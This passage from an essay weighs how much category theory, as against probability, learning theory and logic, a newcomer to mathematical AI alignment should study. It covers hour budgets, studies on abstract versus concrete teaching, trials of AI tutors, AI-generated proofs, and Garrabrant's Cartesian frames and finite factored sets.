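Suppose the statement "both programs cooperate", or *P*, is provable. Then each program can prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and *P* is true. The formal system can carry out this argument, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". By Löb's theorem it therefore proves *P*, and both programs cooperate. If the system proves only true statements, neither program cooperates with one that always defects, because the system can't prove that such a program cooperates. The result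 comes from a paper by Barasz and colleagues that Soares recommends. He adds that when two agents act only on what they can prove about each other, provability logic makes it possible to work out in quadratic time what they will do.

Real AI systems don't decide by searching for proofs, and in the argument above the search can run as long as necessary. Still, few people would guess the outcome without the theorem, and the subject remains active. The Fields Institute course includes a week on interacting agents that covers games between programs that can read each other's code. A student can follow the argument in an afternoon, but needs most of a first course in logic to prove Löb's theorem or notice where else it applies.

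### A budget of 600 hours

If a year of part-time study is a thousand hours, and linear algebra, programming and reading papers take 400 of them, a newcomer has 600 left for all other subjects.

MITx's online course *Probability* lasts 16 weeks, and its entry in the Findcourses course directory lists 10 to 14 hours of work a week. That makes 160 to 224 hours, with a midpoint of 192. MIT (2021) lists its graduate course in statistical learning theory at 12 units. MIT's catalogue equates each unit with about 14 hours of work per term, so the course takes about 168 hours. A first course in logic of the same size would take about another 168.

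Category theory courses vary more in workload. The University of Edinburgh's *Category Theory* carries 10 credits, the same as its *Machine Learning Theory (UG)* (2024), which should take students 100 hours. The University of Bergen allows 270 hours for its master's course in category theory. A serious first course of 150 hours lies between the two.

The table compares a plan that includes a 20-hour introduction to category theory with two plans that include the serious course. The figures in the last row are for trying the new tools on the student's own problems.

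| Subject | Short taste | Serious course, no practice | Serious course, little logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| Learning theory | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| Logic | 168 | 90 | 38 |
| Category theory | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Own problems | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The serious course in category theory takes 130 hours more than the taste. To make room for it, the student can either give up all the practice time and almost half of logic, or keep the practice time and have only 38 hours for logic, which is enough to state and use Löb's theorem but probably not to understand its proof. Giving up practice may be the worse choice. Wentworth regrets that his list doesn't stress enough how important it is to play with each tool, and he suggests keeping ten to twenty hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them.

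A student could also take the hours from probability. The MITx course ends with random processes, and an alignment theorist could probably skip Poisson processes, which describe events that happen at random moments. But that part of the course also covers Markov chains, which underlie the theory of reinforcement learning. A careful student might save thirty hours this way, well short of 130.

All these figures are optimistic for someone who starts with little mathematics. MIT expects students of learning theory to know probability, machine learning and linear algebra already, or to get permission. Edinburgh requires an algebra course before category theory, and students who have also taken group theory or topology have an advantage, because many of the examples come from those subjects. Probability has the fewest prerequisites, which is a good practical reason to start with it.

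### The first 20 hours and the next 130

The choice between category theory and logic depends on how much the next hour of each would add, because nobody has to choose between all of one and all of the other. Wentworth bases his guide on the claim that study in any topic has decreasing marginal returns. The first exposure or two teaches a student what kinds of questions a field studies and what tools it has, so the student at least knows what to look up later.

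If he is right, 20 hours of category theory are easy to justify. MIT's *Applied Category Theory* had no prerequisites. It had 21 hours of classes, with 14 hours of lectures on Fong and Spivak's textbook and seven of discussion, plus three problem sets to do at home. Someone who covers part of this in 20 hours will recognise the main ideas in a paper. The last 20 of 192 hours on probability are unlikely to add as much.

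The next 130 hours are harder to justify. At Edinburgh, a student would spend them learning about adjunctions, representable functors and limits, and practising proofs about them. A student who wants to do research in category theory needs all this. But in the plans above, the same time could cover much of a first course in logic, when each hour of logic still adds a lot.

Newcomers also learn a lot in their first hours of learning theory. Gergely and Kōshin announced a course for people interested in mathematical alignment, with 24 hours of classes over six weeks. They planned to introduce questions about when learning is possible, how many examples it takes, and how an agent should act when it sees only part of its environment. Students needed roughly the mathematical skill of a university mathematics major. A student who took this course and the MIT one would know what both subjects are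 about after about 45 hours, apart from homework.

But returns don't always diminish smoothly. A commenter on Wentworth's guide recommends taking one or two small topics to an extreme, because past a certain point "the whole space suddenly looks completely different". The commenter's example is formal language theory, an normally abstract part of computer science. Someone who has studied enough of it can guess how easy a file format will be to attack, because a program that reads complicated files is in effect a small computer that the attacker can program. Some category theorists describe a similar change of outlook. If that change takes 150 hours of study, someone who stops at 20 will miss it.

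This is a good argument for studying something in depth, but it applies equally to logic or probability. Another commenter, who had worked through much of the pure mathematics curriculum, ranked abstract algebra next after calculus and linear algebra. This commenter kept only a few concepts from most other fields, such as the exact definition of a boundary in topology, and wished for a single book that collected them. That matches Garrabrant's experience of introductory and later classes. On this evidence, a newcomer should expect the benefits of most subjects to come early, and should try several before choosing one to study in depth.

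Even the first 20 hours can yield nothing. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, has been resisting category theory since the mid-1990s. He knows what a category is and has solved very basic textbook exercises, but he wrote in a July 2026 notebook entry, "I just don't get the point". He read about half of a book on mathematical physics that uses categories and enjoyed the mathematical tools, but he retained nothing of the passages explaining that these tools form a category.

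Shalizi's career shows that one can do decades of work in probability and statistics without category theory. It doesn't show what a serious course would give him, since he has never taken one. His entry lists papers to read on categorical probability and causal inference, and he expects to learn the subject once he finds a use for it. His difficulty suggests that knowing plenty of mathematics doesn't guarantee that someone will remember the definitions. A newcomer should probably spend the 20 hours with a particular use in mind, even a modest one such as reading a paper that interests them.

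### A language for joining models

Defenders of category theory can reply that the comparison is unfair because alignment theorists need a common language for joining models, as well as the theorems that probability, learning theory and logic supply. Category theory is meant to provide that language. A student who has learned the other three subjects separately may be unable to combine them.

Probability theory has its own way to combine models. Suppose one team at a freight company finds that a lorry is late with probability 0.4 when it rains. Another team finds that the shop's shelf is empty with probability 0.5 if the lorry is late and 0.1 if it is on time. We can combine the models by summing over the two cases, which gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 that the shelf is empty on a rainy day.

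The sum is correct only if rain affects the shelf solely by delaying the lorry. If rain also keeps shoppers at home, fewer goods sell and 0.26 is too high. Statisticians express such assumptions in causal models, where an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Here, leaving out an arrow from rain to shelf expresses the assumption behind the sum. Wentworth calls causal models the main "language" for turning intuitions about the world into probabilistic models. So at least one of the three subjects already has a language, which students learn along with the theorems.

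Standard causal models don't allow loops, but joining two of them can create one. This happens if one team's model has price affecting demand and the other's has demand affecting price. The usual remedy is to add time, so that today's price affects today's demand, which affects tomorrow's price. This works well enough that a newcomer could do a lot of work before needing anything more general.

The reply is much stronger when the models are of different kinds. A safety case for a delivery robot might combine differential equations for its motors, a probabilistic model of pedestrians and a logical specification of what it must never do. Probability has no general rule for combining these. Category theorists have results about translating each part and then joining the translations, as in Spivak's table of fixed points. Such results could help large teams, which can lose a lot of time when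 their parts don't fit together.

But those teams would still need models to join. Wentworth credits mechanics and differential equations for his ability to model almost anything. He says that before he studied differential equations he knew how to model only small parts of the world, and that afterwards he could model all but small parts of it, at least in principle. Someone who knows category theory but none of the robot's three models can describe how the models ought to fit together, but can't say whether the equations for the motors are right or how often a pedestrian will step into the road.

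## The case for waiting until a problem calls for it

A newcomer can accept that category theory is useful and still put off studying it. On this view, students should spend their first months on whatever their current problem requires, and learn category theory when a problem calls for it. The argument depends on how hard the subject is to learn without preparation, how likely students are to need it, and how much starting late would set them back. AI may have changed the last factor.

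### What to know before the first definition

Nate Soares, who later wrote the guide to MIRI's research, reviewed Benjamin Pierce's textbook *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* in *Book Review* (2013), while he was reading through MIRI's course list. On whether people should learn category theory at all, he wrote, "It depends on your goals." He was glad to have learned it, but described himself as the sort of person who delights in clean abstractions. He expected it to help people who were into mathematics, programming or physics, and didn't recommend that anyone else start there.

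Before reading the book, Soares had used functors in the programming language Haskell and knew some type theory, and he says both made category theory easier. Pierce expects readers to be familiar with proofs, set theory, functional programming and denotational semantics (the mathematical study of what programs mean). Soares had most of this background, and he found that the first five exercises alone corrected a handful of misconceptions. Much of the subject made sense to him once he understood what it means for a diagram to commute.

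In the comments, Risto Saarelma quoted advice from a mathematics forum to take at least one course each in group theory, linear algebra and topology before category theory, because a student without examples from such courses will struggle with the abstractness and probably not see what is going on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied sarcastically that it wasn't as if the textbooks gave any examples. Another reader objected that the examples don't help someone who has never encountered the topological spaces they refer to. Yudkowsky answered that a proper example shows the reader what is happening, which requires diagrams but not a beginner's topology course.

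Saarelma had already looked at many of the diagrams in various textbooks and still had "basically no idea what CT brings to the table". Hearing that category theory unifies formal proofs, topology and quantum mechanics didn't help, because Saarelma couldn't do any of the three by hand. This is only one reader's experience, but it counts against the idea that good diagrams are enough for everyone.

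Some examples of categories require no prior courses. A light switch can be described as a category with one object and two arrows, "leave it" and "flip it", where flipping twice is the same as leaving it alone. A category with one object in which every arrow can be undone is a group, so a beginner can start learning group theory and category theory together.

In *Difficulties with Teaching Category Theory*, Khondaker (2025) asked category theorists what makes their subject hard to teach. John Baez replied that he didn't find it particularly harder to teach than other subjects. He draws categories with three objects or fewer on the board, because students who have seen only infinite categories are more likely to dismiss the subject as abstract nonsense. Another category theorist in the thread, who posts as fosco, has struggled every year since 2020 to teach people who know no mathematics,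 but mainly blames inexperience.

Paolo Perrone gave the most useful reply for a newcomer. He said that category theory often gives names to "patterns that you have already noticed". He points out to students that two functions compose only if the first ends where the second begins, and that matrices behave the same way. He then asks them to define the structure these cases share. Most arrive at the definition of a category, though some leave out the identities.

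If Perrone is right, students need a stock of patterns, but it doesn't have to come from topology. One of his examples is the Markov kernel, a rule that gives the probability of each outcome for each input. Combining the freight company's models of late lorries and empty shelves means composing two Markov kernels. A student who takes a probability course first will do this dozens of times. That is probably better preparation for an alignment theorist than a topology course, since alignment theorists need probability anyway.

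A well-prepared student may still find no use for category theory. Jonathan Graehl, an experienced programmer, had worked through the examples and proofs in Pierce's book and generally understood them, but he enjoyed little of it. In reply to Soares, he called it "cargo-cult" to recommend the book to people who want to program, whether AI or anything else. He meant that they would be copying experts' habits without knowing what the habits are for.

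### Learning on demand

A student can start with alignment papers and learn a piece of mathematics only when an argument that seems important requires it. This approach is lazy in the programmer's sense, where a computer works out a value only when something needs it. A student who believes in foundations learns set theory, logic, algebra and perhaps category theory before reading the papers.

A student who waits until a problem calls for some mathematics has better information about what to study. If five papers in a row use conditional independence and none uses functors, that is a good reason to study probability next. A student who starts with foundations has to guess which of them will matter, and has no clear place to stop, because almost any branch of mathematics might turn out to be useful. That student can also easily mistake studying for progress on alignment, because textbook exercises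 have answers to check against, while someone can work on an open problem for months without any sign that the work is going well.

The usual objection to waiting is that people can't look up an idea they don't know exists. A theorist might spend weeks inventing a condition for two models to agree without realising that it already has a name and a large literature. The mathematics in current papers may also be a poor guide to what alignment will eventually require, especially if the current approaches are wrong. And waiting can turn into avoidance, since a student who finds category theory hard has a reason to decide, each time it comes up, that the problem doesn't need it.

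Almost everyone would make an exception for experience in writing proofs, because it takes a long time to acquire and nearly all theoretical work depends on it. But a student can get it from a course in logic or algebra, and can then learn category theory fairly quickly if they need it.

The serious course in category theory takes 130 hours more than the 20-hour taste. A student who waits until a problem calls for the course may never need to spend those hours. If the need does arise, the student would also lose some time to confusion and interrupted work, say 40 hours. If *p* is the probability of needing the course, waiting therefore takes 170*p* hours on average, which is less than the 130 hours of studying in advance unless *p* is above about 76%.

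A single problem will rarely need the whole course. If one tool is enough and takes about a hundred hours to learn, waiting takes 140*p* hours on average and saves time unless *p* is above 93%.

These sums assume that the student will notice the need, which defenders of foundations dispute. Suppose that someone with only the taste overlooks half of the problems that call for the full course, and that each oversight wastes 300 hours of research. Waiting then takes an average of 235 hours when the need exists (half of 170 plus half of 300), and the threshold falls to 55%. For a student with a 20% chance of needing category theory, each oversight would have to waste about 1,130 hours before early study saved time, which is more than the whole year of part-time study. People do sometimes spend a year on the wrong formalism, but that much waste is a lot to assume.

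The calculation leaves out the benefits of early study that don't depend on a particular problem, such as the habit of checking where each arrow starts and ends. It also leaves out forgetting, since a student who learns about adjunctions three years before using them will probably have to relearn much of the material, as Wentworth would with algorithmic information theory.

### Do abstract rules transfer?

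The case for studying category theory early would be stronger if people who learn abstract rules first found it easier to apply them in new settings. In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler published experiments in *Science* that seemed to show this. They taught undergraduates in Ohio the rules of a group with three elements, which is a category with one object and three arrows.

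Some students learned the rules from arbitrary symbols, such as a flag and a circle. Others learned them from pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full. They had to say how much was left over when they combined two cups. For example, two-thirds and two-thirds make one full cup with one-third left over. Both groups then took a test on a supposed children's game from another country, which combined objects, such as a vase, in unfamiliar ways but followed the same rules.

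In the central experiment, the students who had learned from symbols scored 76% on the game and those who had learned from cups scored 44%, though the two groups had done about equally well on the original rules. According to an Ohio State University press release, *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), students in the other experiments who saw two or even three concrete examples still did no better than chance on the game. Students who saw a concrete example and then the symbols did worse than those who saw only the symbols. Sloutsky concluded that story problems are good for testing what students have learned but bad for teaching it.

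In *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?* (2011), De Bock, Deprez and colleagues repeated part of the study in Belgium and extended it. They suspected that the game favoured the students who had learned from symbols, because its objects were arbitrary symbols too. So they gave some students a second kind of test, about a pizza cut into thirds.

In *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, Trninic, Kapur and Sinha later found a problem with the cups. In the original lesson, the full cup was the element that changes nothing, so combining two full cups made one full cup. Students also saw one-third and two-thirds make a full cup, which is ordinary arithmetic and the wrong intuition for this group, where 1 + 2 = 0. At a Swiss university, the researchers replaced the full cup with an empty one. They also presented every lesson as a children's game,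 because some of the original stories were odd, such as one about a cook who burned part of every pizza.

The table shows the average scores in the three studies, in per cent, as Trninic and colleagues report them.

| Study | Test | Learned from symbols | Learned from cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 38 students | Unfamiliar objects | 76 | 44 |
| Belgium, 105 students | Unfamiliar objects | 75 | 50 |
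| Belgium, 105 students | Pizza | 73 | 84 |
| Switzerland, 76 students | Unfamiliar objects | 78 | 73 |
| Switzerland, 76 students | Tennis balls | 90 | 95 |
| Switzerland, 76 students | A group with five elements | 70 | 78 |

The Belgian students did better when the lesson and the test were of the same kind. In Switzerland, the large advantage of symbols on unfamiliar objects shrank to five points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who used the improved cups also did much better on the original lesson, scoring 95% against 70% for those who used symbols.

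Trninic and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't be sure which mattered, though they suspect the empty cup. They also criticise the earlier studies for dropping students who scored below chance on the first lesson. In their own sample, only students who had learned from symbols scored that low, so dropping such students makes abstract teaching look better than it is, though not by enough to change their results.

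All three studies tested adults, but they are weak evidence about advanced mathematics. The concept was tiny, and most of the Swiss students finished within an hour. The Swiss team also excluded students of mathematics and computer science, who most resemble future alignment theorists. Above all, the researchers told the students that the new game followed the rules they had just learned, a hint that alignment theorists don't get. Early study is supposed to help people recognise a familiar structure without being told it is there, and these experiments didn't test that.

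The experiments do give newcomers who study category theory, at any stage, a reason to meet several kinds of example early. A student who has only seen arrows that are functions may expect every arrow to turn inputs into outputs, and will then be puzzled by a category whose arrows are prices. This is a small version of the problem with the full cup.

### AI tutors and the cost of starting late

A student stuck on a categorical paper in 2013 could consult a textbook or ask on a forum. By late 2026, anyone can ask an AI model to explain a definition in the paper's notation, give a simpler example and set exercises. If this works well, starting late wastes less time. In the calculation above, reducing the 40 hours of confusion to 10 would raise the threshold for taking the full course early from 76% to 93%.

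Some evidence suggests that it can work. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that the AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The AI tutors decided what to teach, planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance. But the GRE is much more elementary than category theory, and people have been preparing students for it for decades.

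The most discouraging result comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a randomised trial that Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half the instructors gave their classes access to an AI tutor that drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was less certain. Students with access also took part less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

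The students' requests suggest one explanation. About 74% asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice and test preparation, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. A student who asks for the solution to an exercise on functors may understand that solution perfectly and still be unable to do the next exercise.

But we may learn very little about AI tutors from the trial. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and roughly 40% of those used it just once. If all the harm came from using it, the average user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. That is not credible, so either access lowered grades in some other way or the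 estimate is wrong. Only two instructors finished the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. The tutor was also based on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available a year later.

A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. It followed 7,200 students in subjects that included probability, statistics and machine learning. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers measured learning with exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The trial was too small to show whether this caused the improvement, but that would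 fit what teachers have long believed about practice.

A newcomer who studies alone has no instructor to set up the tool or assign problems. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes a rule of thumb among education researchers that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. In another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, about half of 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two problems a week with an AI mathematics tutor. Those who did scored higher than similar students who didn't, but they may have been more motivated. Liu thinks part of the appeal was that students could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

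So AI probably makes it easier to start late, at least for students who do the exercises themselves. Soares got most of the value of Pierce's book from doing the exercises, and nothing suggests that asking a model to do them would have corrected his misconceptions. Explaining the work to another person may also help. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that learning improved in a university probability course when some students were graded on their performance in small-group tutorials instead of on written homework. The comparison group had optional sections that some students skipped, so part of the gain may have come from spending more time on the subject. Two newcomers could do much the same for free by meeting every week to explain a definition to each other.

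### Cheap proofs

AI models can also do much of what a course in category theory trains people to do. They now prove major theorems and can write proofs that a computer can check. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the reasons for studying it. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years.

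The STOC committee allows everyone to use AI but requires each paper to come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee wants a conference where speakers can answer basic questions about their results. It doesn't offer evidence that authors who understand their proofs do better research later, though most researchers would expect them to.

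One conclusion is that newcomers should study less category theory. Much of a serious first course is practice in proving results about limits and adjunctions, and an AI model can now write those proofs in minutes. Resolution's AI agents have written a proof far beyond any first course. A theorist with a clear statement to prove no longer needs to be good at proving it.

This is true, but making proofs easier to produce lowers the value of practising them in every subject, including learning theory and logic, so it doesn't help a newcomer choose among them. It does weaken the case for the 130 hours that follow the taste, because in category theory those hours are spent largely on proofs. A student would still want enough practice in some subject to follow a proof and see which assumptions it uses.

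The other conclusion is that newcomers should study more, because the work left for people is choosing definitions and checking that they describe what we care about. A proof checker only confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions.

The two haulage firms in the earlier example have routes that meet only in Lisbon. A theorist might ask an AI model to prove that if neither firm can take a load from Porto to Madrid, the merged firm can't either. If the theorist has defined a merger as two fleets that operate side by side and never exchange loads, the theorem is true and the checker accepts the proof. But the theorem is useless, because a real merged firm would move the load to another lorry in Lisbon. Someone could make the same mistake by proving that a group of AI agents is safe under a definition in which the agents never send each other messages.

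A reader who knows that processes can compose in sequence as well as in parallel has a good chance of noticing the gap. In this example, noticing it takes a few minutes and no proofs. In a long paper about elaborate categories, it could take much more work, and if an AI model wrote the definitions, its output might not mention the gap.

I find the second conclusion more convincing, but it supports a different kind of study from the usual course. The student should learn to read a definition and test it on the smallest possible cases, looking for something it wrongly allows or rules out. A few dozen hours of this would probably help more than the same time spent on proofs about limits. The student also has to know the thing being defined. The mistake about the merger is obvious to anyone who has worked in freight, with or without category theory.

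Models may also get good at criticising definitions, and nobody knows how long people will stay better at it. This uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a student who puts off the long course can decide later, based on what the tools can do by then.

An exchange in January 2026 shows how hard it can be for a beginner to check a claim. In *Use of Higher Gauge Theory in AI?*, Kaminsky (2026) asked a forum of category theorists about LinkedIn posts that described transformers, the networks behind language models, as "computational gauge fields" with mathematical guarantees. The term "gauge field" comes from physics, and the posts also mentioned toposes, an advanced kind of category. Kaminsky was suspicious but found the idea appealing, and didn't feel well enough read in AI to judge it.

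Within two hours, three people had dismissed it. Kevin Carlson said it was clearly AI-written and contained nothing that even began to look like a real idea. Baez, who co-wrote one of the papers that started higher gauge theory, said none of it made sense and told Kaminsky to learn mathematics from textbooks, not LinkedIn.

A first course in category theory might not have helped much here, since such courses don't teach gauge theory, so this episode is a weaker argument for studying more than it looks. Some of the clues required no mathematics at all. The first person to reply, fosco, noticed odd lettering of the kind that spammers use to get past filters, and searched for one of the technical terms without finding it anywhere. Kaminsky also got a reliable answer quickly by asking people who knew. Asking takes much less time than 130 hours of study, though it will stop working if thousands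 of people send the same few experts AI-written theories to check.

A student who waits should decide in advance when to start. One reasonable rule is to start when the same categorical idea has kept them from understanding a second important paper, or when they want to use a definition but can't think of both one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. At that point it makes sense to learn only the concept involved, while working through the paper, and leave the rest of the textbook for later.

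## What category theory has contributed to alignment theory

Some people advise newcomers to start with category theory, others to start with probability and logic, and others to wait. They disagree about whether category theory has given alignment theorists results they would not have reached with plainer mathematics, whether a small part of it is useful when learned alone, and whether a newcomer's work will require it. Only the first question is about the past, and few alignment theorists have built on category theory, so the record is short enough to examine case by case.

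### A language or a source of results

In the comments on his 2020 introduction, Wentworth complained that most applications of category theory he had seen put something into categorical language and then did little with it. He added that nobody can tell whether these formulations are the right ones until people do something with them.

The professor whose question Pierre R took to a forum of category theorists made a similar distinction. She did not think that restating a problem with functors and natural transformations was enough to make category theory essential. Her standard was the study of Hopf algebras, a kind of algebraic structure, where she said category theory is necessary to reach the classification theorems. Pierre R, a beginner, tended to think that category theory was essential to any paper that used it meaningfully.

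No one in the thread offered a paper that met her standard. But if John Baez is right that category theory helps applied work more through software than through theorems, a search for theorems could miss much of the benefit.

The professor's standard, read literally, is also nearly impossible to meet, because a patient mathematician can rewrite almost any categorical proof about ordinary objects in terms of sets and functions. It is more useful to ask which of three roles category theory played in a result. It was a necessity if the result would be unreasonably hard to state or prove without it. It was a source if somebody had the idea because they knew category theory, even if the final proof doesn't use any. It was a convenience if it only made the work shorter or tidier.

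Cases where category theory led researchers to an idea matter to a newcomer almost as much as cases where the idea required it, since having the idea is often the hard part. But they are hard to identify, because we can't know whether the researchers would have had the idea anyway. The best evidence is what researchers say about their own work, and whether other people reached the same idea without category theory.

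Category theory is easy to see in Cartesian frames, string machines and causal abstraction, so they are favourable examples of its contribution. Much of alignment theory uses no category theory, including the proof that two programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other's code.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames draw on more than category theory. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of lecture slides, lists three conceptual sources: Marcus Hutter's model of an agent interacting with an environment, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory.

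A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of ways the environment might be, and · is a function that gives a world *a* · *e* for each option *a* and environment *e*. A frame is easiest to read as a table, like this one for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
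| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

An agent that doesn't know the weather has only the first two rows, while an agent that sees the weather before deciding has all four.

An agent controls a set of worlds if every world in one row is in the set and no world in another row is. Both agents control whether there is an umbrella. Only the informed agent controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, because its third row always gives a match and its fourth never does.

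A set of worlds is observable if, for any two options, the agent can follow one when the world is in the set and the other when it is not. More exactly, for any options *a* and *b* there must be an option *c* that gives the same world as *a* whenever *c*'s result is in the set, and the same world as *b* whenever *c*'s result is not. The informed agent can observe rain because, unlike the uninformed agent, it has the options of carrying the umbrella only in rain and carrying it only in sun.

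Garrabrant then adds a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, where every option leads to the same world. The agent then controls nothing, because every row contains the meteor world. Oddly, it still counts as observing the meteor, because choosing between two options makes no difference there. Small cases like this are a good way to find out what a definition means.

Garrabrant proves that if there is at least one possible environment, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable. Suppose that an agent could observe whether it carries an umbrella, and that in some environment one option led to an umbrella and another to none. The agent would then also have an option that acts like the second if there is an umbrella and like the first if there isn't. In that environment, this option would lead to an umbrella exactly when it led to none, which is impossible. So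 in each environment, an observable set must contain either all the worlds the agent's options could lead to or none of them. But if the set were also controllable, every environment would have one option leading to a world inside the set and another leading to a world outside it.

This neat result about agency can be stated and proved without category theory. Garrabrant uses category theory to compare frames. Let *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) and *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. A morphism from *C* to *D* is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* back to *E*, such that *a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every option *a* in *A* and environment *f* in *F*.

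There is a morphism from the uninformed agent's frame to the informed agent's, in which *g* maps each of the two options to itself and *h* leaves the weather unchanged. There is no morphism in the other direction. The two sides of the equation must be the same world, so *h* has to match rain with rain and sun with sun. "Carry only in rain" would then need a matching row, which the uninformed agent doesn't have. Garrabrant interprets a morphism from *C* to *D* as meaning that *D*'s agent is at least as strong as *C*'s.

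He also found a flaw in this reading. Suppose two parties reach a deal only if both sign, and compare this frame with one in which there are no choices and no deal. Morphisms go both ways, but the frames are not equivalent. The agent in the first frame is stronger because it has an extra option, while the agent in the second is stronger because the other party has fewer ways to interfere. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant uses an example of this kind to show that his intuitive statement had confused two notions of strength. The formal definition exposed an ambiguity in the informal statement, which is the benefit advocates of category theory promise.

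### What came from Chu spaces

Mathematicians had already studied these tables for decades as Chu spaces. Garrabrant says so at the start of *Additive Operations*, and describes most of that post and the next as standard facts about Chu spaces plus his interpretation of them as statements about agency. The morphisms, the sums and products of frames, and the duality that swaps rows with columns all came from the existing theory. He also took much of his notation from linear logic, a branch of logic closely related to Chu spaces.

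Suppose it is certainly raining in one frame and certainly sunny in another, and the agent in each can carry an umbrella or not. In the standard product from the theory of Chu spaces, the new agent picks one option from each frame, and the new environment picks which frame to play. This gives four rows and two columns, and the result is exactly the informed agent's table. Garrabrant could therefore use a construction that mathematicians had already defined for other reasons, once he noticed that it describes an agent that sees which situation it is in before it acts.

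Knowing the category also gave Garrabrant a new definition of a subagent, an agent that is part of another as a member is part of a team. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, he recalls giving several definitions, one of them "kind of opaque, but very short". That one uses a special frame in which the agent picks a world and the environment does nothing. *C* is a subagent of *D* if every morphism from *C* to that frame factors through *D*, meaning that it is a morphism from *C* to *D* followed by one from *D* to the frame. Roughly, whatever the member does to the world goes through the team. Garrabrant trusted this definition because it agreed with his more intuitive ones, and he took its simplicity as a sign that he had found a real division in the subject.

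Category theory was therefore a source of ideas for Cartesian frames, mainly ways to compare and combine agents. It also made facts about those operations easier to prove, since many proofs already existed. The theorem about control and observation did not require it.

The definitions of Cartesian frames were also clear enough to put into software. In the discussion accompanying Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Ramana Kumar mentioned that he had formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. This is a small example of the benefit Baez had in mind, though people can use a proof checker without learning category theory.

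The theory has received modest attention since then. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), the published version, still uses the mathematics of Chu spaces. Garrabrant (2021) said that his co-authors had rewritten it for philosophers. He had by then moved on to a different framework.

### Why the next framework used partitions

Garrabrant told AXRP that he was unsatisfied at the end of his work on Cartesian frames. A frame takes the agent's options and the environment's options as given and treats their combination as a product, so one can change either part without changing the other. He wanted to know what justifies dividing a situation into independent parts.

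In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) finds the same gap in Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics. These methods start from a list of variables, so someone has already chosen how to describe the world. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may be working with the wrong variables before looking at any data. Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of possible outcomes and considers every variable that can be defined on it. Each variable is a partition, a way of sorting the outcomes into groups that don't overlap.

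The four umbrella worlds show why this is useful. Three yes-or-no questions each split them evenly: whether there is an umbrella, whether it is raining, and whether the umbrella matches the weather. The answers to any two of these questions pick out exactly one world. Each question partitions the worlds, and a set of partitions that works this way is called a factorization. Four worlds have four factorizations, three from the pairs of questions and a trivial one that puts each world in its own group. Six worlds have 61. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers, and added one in April 2021.

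Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the person carries an umbrella on 30%, and these are independent. The umbrella then matches the weather on 62% of days (6% with both rain and umbrella, 56% with neither). A match is not independent of carrying an umbrella, because it happens on only 20% of umbrella days, compared with 62% of all days. The data therefore support the factorization into umbrella and weather. In Garrabrant's theory, one variable comes before another if every factor needed to work out the first is also needed to work out the second. Carrying an umbrella comes before matching, because a match depends on both the umbrella and the weather. Pearl's basic methods have trouble here, since the umbrella and the weather completely determine whether there is a match.

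Garrabrant's main theorem says that two variables are conditionally orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given that third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Conditional orthogonality is a structural condition that depends only on the factorization, not on any probabilities. His proof uses the factoring of polynomials. He said on AXRP that he was extracting a "combinatorial fragment" of independence, and he began his introductory talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, with what he called a short combinatorics talk.

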